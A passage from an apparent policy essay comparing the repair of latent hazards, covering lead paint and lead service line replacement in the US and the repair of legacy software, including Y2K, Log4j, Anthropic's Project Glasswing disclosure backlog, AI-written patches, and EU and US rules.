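Treatment at that point may not undo the damage. In a trial of 780 young children with blood lead between 20 and 44, the drug succimer lowered blood lead, but the children who took it did no better on later tests of thinking and behaviour than those who received a placebo. Removing the source may achieve more. The economists Stephen Billings and Kevin Schnepel studied children in Charlotte, North Carolina, where two high blood tests made a family eligible for a home investigation and other help. Compared with similar children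 who had only one high test, they found that the help largely reversed the later problems at school and with the law. The help also included medical care and nutrition advice, so it is unclear how much the repairs contributed.

The number of American homes with lead hazards has changed little. A national survey in 2018–19 estimated that 34.6 million homes still contained lead paint. Estimates of how many have a lead hazard, such as peeling paint or contaminated dust, range from about 22 million to 29 million, depending partly on how much lead in dust counts as dangerous. A survey in 1998–2000 found 24 million homes with hazards. In 2000 a federal task force set out to eliminate childhood lead poisoning by 2010. Blood lead levels fell a great deal, but tens of millions of hazardous homes were still in use in 2010.

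### What repairing a home costs and achieves

Federal grants have paid for repairs as well as information. An evaluation of grants to 14 states and cities found that children's blood lead had fallen by 37% two years after workers treated their homes. The evaluation had no untreated comparison group. Blood lead was falling across the country and usually falls as toddlers grow older, so the repairs probably caused only part of the decline.

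In 2009 the economist Elise Gould estimated that controlling lead paint hazards would cost $1,200 per home for screening and temporary measures, such as repainting and cleaning up dust, and $10,800 for full removal. She estimated that each dollar spent would bring $17–221 in benefits. That range is wide, and most of the benefit is a forecast of how much more children would earn with higher IQs. But even a tenth of her lowest estimate would exceed the cost.

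Repairs can also start before a child is poisoned. Since 2006, Rochester, New York, has inspected older rental homes for lead as a condition of renting them out. Between 1997 and 2011, the share of children with high blood lead in the surrounding county fell 2.4 times as fast as in New York State as a whole. The inspections can explain only part of this difference, because they began nine years into that period.

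### The search for lead water pipes

The earlier 1991 federal rule on lead pipes relied mainly on corrosion treatment. A utility had to replace pipes only if tap water still contained too much lead after treatment. It then had to replace 7% of the portions it owned each year and offer to replace the customer's portion at the customer's expense, according to EPA's *Strategies to Achieve Full Lead Service Line Replacement* (2019). This encouraged partial replacements, which can increase exposure.

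The 2024 rule requires utilities to replace lead pipes regardless of the lead levels measured at the tap. They must finish within ten years of November 2027, replacing an average of 10% a year. In homes with a lead service line, the line contributes about 50–75% of the lead at the tap, according to research cited in EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024). Much of the rest comes from plumbing inside the building, which the rule does not require utilities to replace.

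Utilities first have to find the lead pipes. Most had no inventory when EPA surveyed them in 2021, according to its *Update to the 7th Drinking Water Infrastructure Needs Survey and Assessment* (2025). The deadline for a first inventory was October 2024. Nearly two years later, about 6,300 water systems serving 3.8 million people had not submitted one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Most of these systems are small, including mobile home parks and schools. Even in the inventories they completed, utilities listed one in five service lines nationwide as unknown material. Chicago's staff are searching millions of old work orders for clues to what the city's lines are made of.

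These gaps make the national total very uncertain. EPA's *Service Line Inventory* estimates that there are about 4 million lead lines, down from EPA's previous estimate of 9 million. States have confirmed 3 million of them (including some galvanized steel pipes that can hold lead), and the other million is EPA's guess about the unknown pipes. The environmental group NRDC, a party to the court case over the rule, doubts the new figure. In *The EPA Now Says There Aren’t 9 Million Lead Pipes*, it notes that EPA assumed there was no lead in systems for which states had reported no data, and that utilities had listed more than 24 million pipes as unknown. If a quarter of those were lead, the total would be back at 9 million.

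Unknown pipes also raise a utility's yearly target, because they count towards the number it must replace. A town with 500 known lead pipes and 2,000 of unknown material would have to replace 250 a year instead of 50, though the target would fall as it showed that unknown pipes were safe. The rule therefore gives utilities a reason to identify their pipes, unlike the lead paint law, which rewards owners for not checking for lead.

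### The cost of replacing the pipes

Replacing 4 million pipes at $8,000–15,000 each would cost $32–60 billion, and replacing 9 million would cost $72–135 billion. The American Water Works Association, the utilities' trade body, puts the cost at more than $100 billion. That is plausible for 9 million pipes, but for 4 million it would mean more than $25,000 each. The $15 billion that Congress set aside in 2021 would cover only 1–1.9 million replacements, even if utilities spent none of it on finding pipes.

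EPA expects the rule to bring $13.5–25.1 billion a year in benefits, against annual costs of $1.5–2.0 billion. The benefits include fewer deaths from heart disease in adults and higher IQs in children. These forecasts depend on how much lead people take in from their pipes, but even if EPA overestimated the benefits sixfold, they would still exceed the costs.

### Who pays for the pipe on private land

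A typical lead service line runs partly under the street and partly under private property. EPA encourages utilities to replace the private part at no direct cost to the owner, but does not require it. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Who Pays for the Lead Service Line?* that the owner should pay. The utility would advance the money and take a lien on the property, a claim it could collect through the property tax system. Repaying $10,000 over ten years would cost about $83 a month before interest. Hopkins expects customers without lead pipes to turn against EPA's rule if utilities raise everyone's rates instead.

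His political point is serious, but the case for making owners pay is weaker than he suggests. Many owners never chose lead. Chicago, for example, required lead service lines until 1986, according to NRDC's *Final Brief of Respondent-Intervenors* (2026). When the owner is a landlord, the children who benefit most may be the tenants'.

Charging owners may also slow the work. Large utilities reported in AMWA's *Comments on Federalism Consultation for LCRI* (2022) that many customers refuse a replacement even when it is partly or fully subsidised, often because they distrust the government. A lien does not solve this unless replacement is compulsory. EPIC's *LSL Policy Lowdown* (2026) reports that Trenton, New Jersey, made replacement compulsory and free to homeowners, and has replaced more than 11,000 lines, with 19,000 to go. EPIC also reports that Wausau, Wisconsin, is considering whether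 to borrow the full cost, let owners repay it over time, or charge them from about $2,000 to more than $5,000 each.

### The rule in court

The utilities' association has sued to overturn the 2024 rule. The main dispute is over which pipes a public water system controls, because federal law limits EPA's authority to those. The association argues that a utility controls only the pipes it owns, while EPA argues that it controls any pipe it can get access to and replace. A federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 30 September 2026. Kutzing and McProud, in *Challenges to the LCRI*, write that the judges did not seem fully persuaded by either side, and guess that a ruling may come in spring 2027. If the association wins on this point, utilities may go back to replacing only their own part of each pipe, the kind of replacement most likely to raise lead levels.

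The association also argues that there are too few workers to finish in ten years. The Daily Herald reports that EPA studied dozens of utilities and concluded that the vast majority could meet that deadline. Utilities with very many lead pipes can get more time if the ten-year schedule would require them to replace more than 39 lines a year for every 1,000 connections, according to the National League of Cities' *Understanding New Lead and Copper Rule Requirements for Local Governments* (2024). At that pace, a city where every line was lead would need almost 26 years. Chicago had about 393,000 lines to replace and planned in 2025 to replace 8,300 a year, which would take about 47 years.

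The rule remains in force, and the Trump administration is defending it even though the Biden administration wrote it. In August 2026 EPA issued guidance on the rule. Critics quoted in *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (Willson, 2026) say the guidance offers utilities work-arounds that could delay replacement. Funding is a more immediate worry, because in May EPA announced the last of five yearly rounds of the $15 billion programme (EPIC, *2026 Lead Pipe Funding*, 2026), more than a year before utilities have to start replacing pipes under the rule.

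### Why some clean-ups finish and others stall

Newark, New Jersey, replaced about 23,000 lead lines in less than three years, at roughly $8,000 each. It had expected the work to take eight years or more. The city borrowed the money quickly, so owners paid nothing, and it passed a law that let crews work without the owner's consent. But the speed made the work harder to check. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged two people at one of the contractors with leaving lead pipes in the ground while claiming to have replaced them.

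Flint also had money, but its pipe records were poor. A 2017 legal settlement required the city to finish replacing its lead pipes by January 2020, but the work took until July 2025. Crews dug at more than 28,000 properties to replace nearly 11,000 lead pipes. At most of the properties, the pipe did not need replacing.

More than half of New York's municipalities did not spend their share of the $30 million that the state set aside for lead pipes in 2018, partly because the state's guidance was unclear, according to a state audit described in Route Fifty's *Data will be key to lead pipe removal efforts, nonprofit says* (2026). In the same state, 951 of 2,951 water systems missed the inventory deadline. A town that doesn't know where its lead pipes are will struggle to apply for money to replace them.

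Nearly all these duties fall on owners, utilities and taxpayers instead of the companies that made the materials. Columbus, Ohio, sued lead pipe manufacturers in April 2026. Suits against paint makers have recovered some money, including a $305 million settlement in California, which would cover full removal in about 28,000 homes at Gould's price. Making owners pay can get an old hazard removed, but it gives manufacturers no reason to be more careful with the next material.

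## Repairing software already in use

Software only partly meets the seventh condition, that removal is costly. Replacing lead pipes means digging at every house, whereas a software company can copy a patch (a corrected piece of code) to a million computers for almost nothing. But someone has to write the patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and install it, and abandoned software has nobody to do this.

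### What a late repair costs

Repairing the clinic's unsafe query means changing two lines of code. It takes more work to notice the flaw, test every screen that uses the query, and get each customer to install the new version. If the software company has closed, the clinic may not have the source code (the version that programmers can read and edit). Without it, the clinic can filter out suspicious input before it reaches the program, disconnect the program from the internet, or replace it. Filtering, like sealing asbestos in place, is cheaper than removing the hazard, but it fails if an attacker finds a wording that the filter doesn't catch.

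Programmers often repeat that a fault costs 100 times more to fix after release than during design. The usual source is a study by IBM's "Systems Sciences Institute", but the programmer Laurent Bossavit could trace the figure only to course notes. In 2016 Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects and found no general tendency for later fixes to take more effort. Their data mostly concern delays during development, so they don't show what happens once thousands of customers have a copy. A late repair may take little more work than an early one if a single attentive owner looks after the program, but far more if the program has thousands of owners or nobody responsible for it.

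### The year-2000 repairs

The largest software repair effort so far dealt with programs that stored years as two digits. The thorough solution was to store four digits, which meant changing every file and program that used the dates. A cheaper one, called windowing, was to read a range such as 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and the other numbers as years in the 1900s. Some of these ranges ran out in January 2020, and several systems failed again. The programmers had replaced one latent flaw with another, probably expecting the programs to be out of use by then.

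American law required companies to report on their Year 2000 repairs and gave them some protection from lawsuits. In August 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission told public companies to disclose how ready they were, what the work would cost and what could go wrong. Many feared that plaintiffs would use these statements against them, and that October Congress largely barred plaintiffs from using good-faith statements about readiness as evidence. A second law, in July 1999, gave companies up to 90 days to respond and fix a problem before a customer could sue, and capped punitive damages against small businesses.

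This combination avoided the weakness of the American lead paint law, which gives landlords a reason not to test. A similar protection could encourage software companies to search their old code for flaws. The protection would have to end if a company found a serious flaw and did not fix it, because otherwise the company could gain protection by writing the flaw down.

The US Commerce Department estimated that the repairs cost the country about $100 billion, including more than $8 billion for the federal government. Worldwide forecasts ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. These totals are rough, partly because many organisations used the deadline to replace old computers they would soon have replaced anyway.

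Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the repair effort was necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of it was unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that had prepared far less also had few failures. Defenders reply that these places depended less on linked computers and benefited from corrected products that American suppliers had already shipped. The low failure rate among the less prepared suggests that checking everything in advance wasted money, but it doesn't show that banks could have left their central systems alone.

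Waiting for software to fail before repairing it works well when people notice the failure quickly and can reverse it. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer with a year-2000 fault miscalculated pregnant women's ages and therefore their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results between January and May 2000 before staff discovered the fault. By then it was too late for some of them to have the further tests they should have been offered.

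### Log4j

Log4j is software that records what a program does. From 2013, a flaw in it let an attacker take over a server by getting Log4j to record a short piece of text, for example by typing the text into a chat box. There was no fixed deadline for repairing the flaw, and many owners of affected systems didn't know they had it. Log4j's developers, mostly volunteers, released a patch in December 2021 and three more versions that month as researchers found further problems.

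Finding the copies of Log4j was harder than writing the patch. Google's researchers counted about 35,000 affected Java packages, and in more than 80% of them Log4j was inside another component, or a component of that component. Each of those components usually needed an update before the final program was safe. One US government department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response.

In July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, called the Log4j flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. At the end of 2023, Veracode found the original flaw in 2.8% of about 38,000 applications. Most owners had therefore dealt with it within two years, but fixing the rest may take many more. These applications belonged to organisations that scanned their code, so the share elsewhere was probably higher.

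### Project Glasswing

In Project Glasswing, finding flaws became much easier than fixing them. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026, giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that flaws could be found and fixed before attackers had similar models. Anthropic considered the model too easy to misuse for general release. About 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, many of them in power, water and health care.

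Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. In the standard procedure, one of six outside security firms reproduces a flaw the model found, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the people who maintain the project's code. Anthropic sends other reports to maintainers without this check.

The May figures below come from a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard in Coopersmith's mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). "Reported" means that Anthropic told the maintainers, not the public.

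| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Reported flaws rose by 3,491 and patches by 532, or about one patch for every six or seven new reports. At that pace of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic sent them no more reports. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic removed many duplicates and some withdrawn findings from the November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

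The 12% looks worse than it is because a large share of the reports came after the summer, and maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. But recent reports don't explain the whole backlog. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, more than five months later they would cover only 39% of the reports made by that date. Some of the other reports may have been duplicates.

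Maintainers are short of time. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that some had asked it to slow down to give them more time to design patches, and that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, told Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, that he spends almost all his days working through reports. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers also have to review the code that contributors produce with AI, which adds to their workload.

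Companies with paid staff have moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws it found in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and careful private disclosure. The flaws in the two groups may differ, however, so the comparison is weak evidence of how hard either group is to fix.

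### Doubts about the Glasswing figures

Some of the backlog may not need repairing. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that maintainers had patched almost nothing, and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which will let outsiders check later that nobody has altered the record, but the fingerprint doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious.

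The outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach them. It excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, which make up 63% of all reports.

Stenberg's experience was much worse. He had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Curl is an unusually hard test because people have inspected it closely for years, leaving fewer real flaws to find. A neglected project would probably get a higher share of valid reports but have fewer people to act on them.

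The model also overrates severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the model's ratings with those of maintainers for some findings, as of September. The model rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

The number of patches is uncertain too. According to Poireault, Garrity found 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger in November, compared with 629 on the dashboard. The two sources list nearly the same number of reported flaws and differ mainly on fixes. The ledger may be slower to record fixes, but Anthropic hasn't explained the difference. If 217 is right, the share patched was about 4%. On either count, most reports had not led to a patch.

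Glasswing tests repair capacity. It does not test AI-generated code specifically, because much of the code it scans was written by people, and some is very old. Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026) reports that an earlier Claude model found serious flaws that had gone undetected for decades, so people must have written them. The backlog still matters for AI-generated code, because the same maintainers will have to repair much of that code too.

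Checking AI findings before sending them can save maintainers work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This moves the sorting to the companies that generate the findings, which are better able to pay for it. But thorough checking also delays reports of real flaws. By November, the security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed only 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate flaws.

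### From patch to installation

A patch protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic's count doesn't cover installation. A patch also may not reach the version people use. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses security fixes that developers have made in a project's main code but not in a released version. Attackers can study such a fix and attack users who have no update to install.

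Website owners also have to pay for updating their software. *At Machine Speed*, a blog post by the web developer Ott, describes reading the release notes, testing each update and installing it, ideally on the same day. Ott used to skip minor updates to save clients money, but no longer thinks this is safe. If AI tools double the number of security updates, owners will either pay for more of this work or fall further behind. Automatic updates are the obvious answer for most small sites. A hospital may still need to test updates first, because a faulty one, like CrowdStrike's, can stop its computers as effectively as an attack.

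### Whether AI can write the patches

AI tools can already write many patches. In August 2025, DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted in real open-source projects and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Models have improved a lot since then, and many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches.

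A more recent experiment looked for new flaws that repairs introduce. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write small Python programs for 26 tasks. A separate model reviewed each program, and the original model then repaired its code using the review, examples of similar flaws and security guidelines. Two static analysis tools scanned the code before and after the repair. The average number of findings per program fell 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78. It fell 57% when the model was also given the scanners' findings.

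The 57% is probably too favourable, because the scanners that graded the repairs had also told the model what to fix. None of the study's four measures covers whether the program still worked as intended, so removing a useful feature could count as a successful repair. The programs were also small and new, whereas a maintainer may have to repair a large program that nobody fully understands.

Between 15% and 22% of the repairs added at least one type of finding that the earlier scan had not shown. If one repair in five adds a flaw, clearing 100 flaws takes about 125 repairs, because the new flaws also need repairs, and some of those add more flaws. That is a modest amount of extra work if someone scans the program again after each repair. Without another scan, the owner may believe the program is clean after the first 100 repairs, when it contains 20 new flaws. Human repairs have the same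 weakness, as the first Log4j patch showed.

The organisers of the DARPA competition tested whether each patch stopped the flaw and kept the program working, which seems a good way to check AI patches. Many old programs have no such tests, so someone has to write them first. AI can help write them, but a person who knows what the program is for should decide what it must still do. Automatic repair is therefore least reliable for the abandoned programs that most need it, and most promising for well-tested software with an active owner.

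### The EU's duty to support software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers repair flaws in software after they sell it. It entered into force in December 2024, but its duties start in stages, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and the main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

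Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers do not have to report flaws that nobody has attacked, so the rules will not produce a count of latent flaws.

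From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, or less if people are likely to use the product for a shorter time (European Union, 2024). If flaws in these products last as long as those studied by Alexopoulos and colleagues, about 30% will still be in the code after five years. A longer period would cover more of them, but would also raise the cost of small products and could keep some off the market.

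The EU Cyber Resilience Act does little about software already in use. Products that companies put on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from its main duties unless someone substantially modifies them, though the reporting duties do cover them. The US Toxic Substances Control Act treated existing chemicals similarly. The Cyber Resilience Act also doesn't apply to programs that an organisation writes only for itself, which may include a lot of AI-generated code.

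Open-source developers have lighter duties or none. Volunteers who publish code outside any commercial activity are not manufacturers under the Act. The Act has a separate category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to have a documented security policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities. Stewards don't face the Act's fines.

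Under the Act, a company that sells a product containing open-source code has full duties for that product. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the component's maintainer and share the code for any fix it has written. This is one of the Act's most useful rules because it could give maintainers patches along with the reports, though they will still have to review the patches.

### US orders to patch and replace

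In the United States, the clearest repair duties fall on one group of software users, federal civilian agencies. Since November 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA's original order normally gave agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if the flaw's CVE number dated from before 2021. A separate emergency order on 17 December 2021 gave them six days to patch or otherwise protect internet-facing systems affected by the Log4j flaw.

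The list lets agencies concentrate on the small share of flaws that attackers use. The security ratings company Bitsight found in 2024 that organisations worldwide took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others. The list probably caused only part of that difference, because organisations have good reason to hurry when attackers are using a flaw. The main weakness is that the duty to fix a flaw usually begins only after somebody has been attacked, much as American cities inspected many homes for lead only after a child was poisoned.

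In February 2026 CISA also ordered agencies to find routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of their networks that no longer receive security updates, and to replace them over the following 12 to 18 months. Such an order works even when the maker has gone out of business, because the user carries it out. A similar order would also suit the clinic's abandoned program, but a small clinic would need help paying for a replacement.

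### Who should pay for software without an owner

Money for shared software has often come only after a disaster. OpenSSL encrypts traffic for much of the web, yet its foundation typically received $2,000 a year in donations before the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, according to eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?*. The initial publicity brought in another $9,000, and large technology companies then promised millions.

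In October 2026, many websites went down because of problems with PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, makes much the same argument, blaming dependence on a few volunteers and calling for companies to contribute both money and people. PHP already had some funding, however, which was evidently not enough to prevent the outages. The PHP Foundation (2026) pays developers with donations and had received a security grant from Alpha-Omega, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had paid for an earlier security audit.

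Abandoned components may now have someone to fix them. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced Akrites, a joint effort with companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites is to act as "maintainer of last resort" and fix the latest version. The effort covers only open-source packages that its members consider critical, and users of older versions would still have to upgrade.

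AI developers are also contributing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, following earlier donations of $4 million. The credits pay for using Claude but not for maintainers' time, which is scarcer.

Writing the patches would not be very expensive. If each of the 4,458 unpatched Glasswing reports took one programmer two full weeks, the work would take about 190 people a year. At $200,000 each, this would cost $38 million, or about $8,500 per flaw. Replacing one lead pipe costs about as much, but a patch can protect every user of the program. The estimate is probably too high for these reports, since some are false or minor and the two-week average need not mean full-time work. It excludes the cost of installing patches and of dealing with the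 roughly 30,000 candidates that nobody has reviewed. A shortage of programmers who know the code may also be a bigger obstacle than funding.

Companies that sell products containing a shared component should pay most of the cost of maintaining it. They profit from the component, and the Cyber Resilience Act will make many of them responsible for its flaws. AI developers that scan other people's code should pay for checking what they find. Public money makes sense for components that many people rely on but few companies include in products they sell, because otherwise each user has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

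None of this helps when a company fails and its customers can't get the source code. Large customers sometimes require a supplier to leave a copy with a third party, which releases it if the supplier closes. Regulators could require this for software that holds sensitive records, along with a small prepaid sum for repairs. The clinic could then hire someone to change the two lines, or have an AI tool do it and pay a programmer to check the result.
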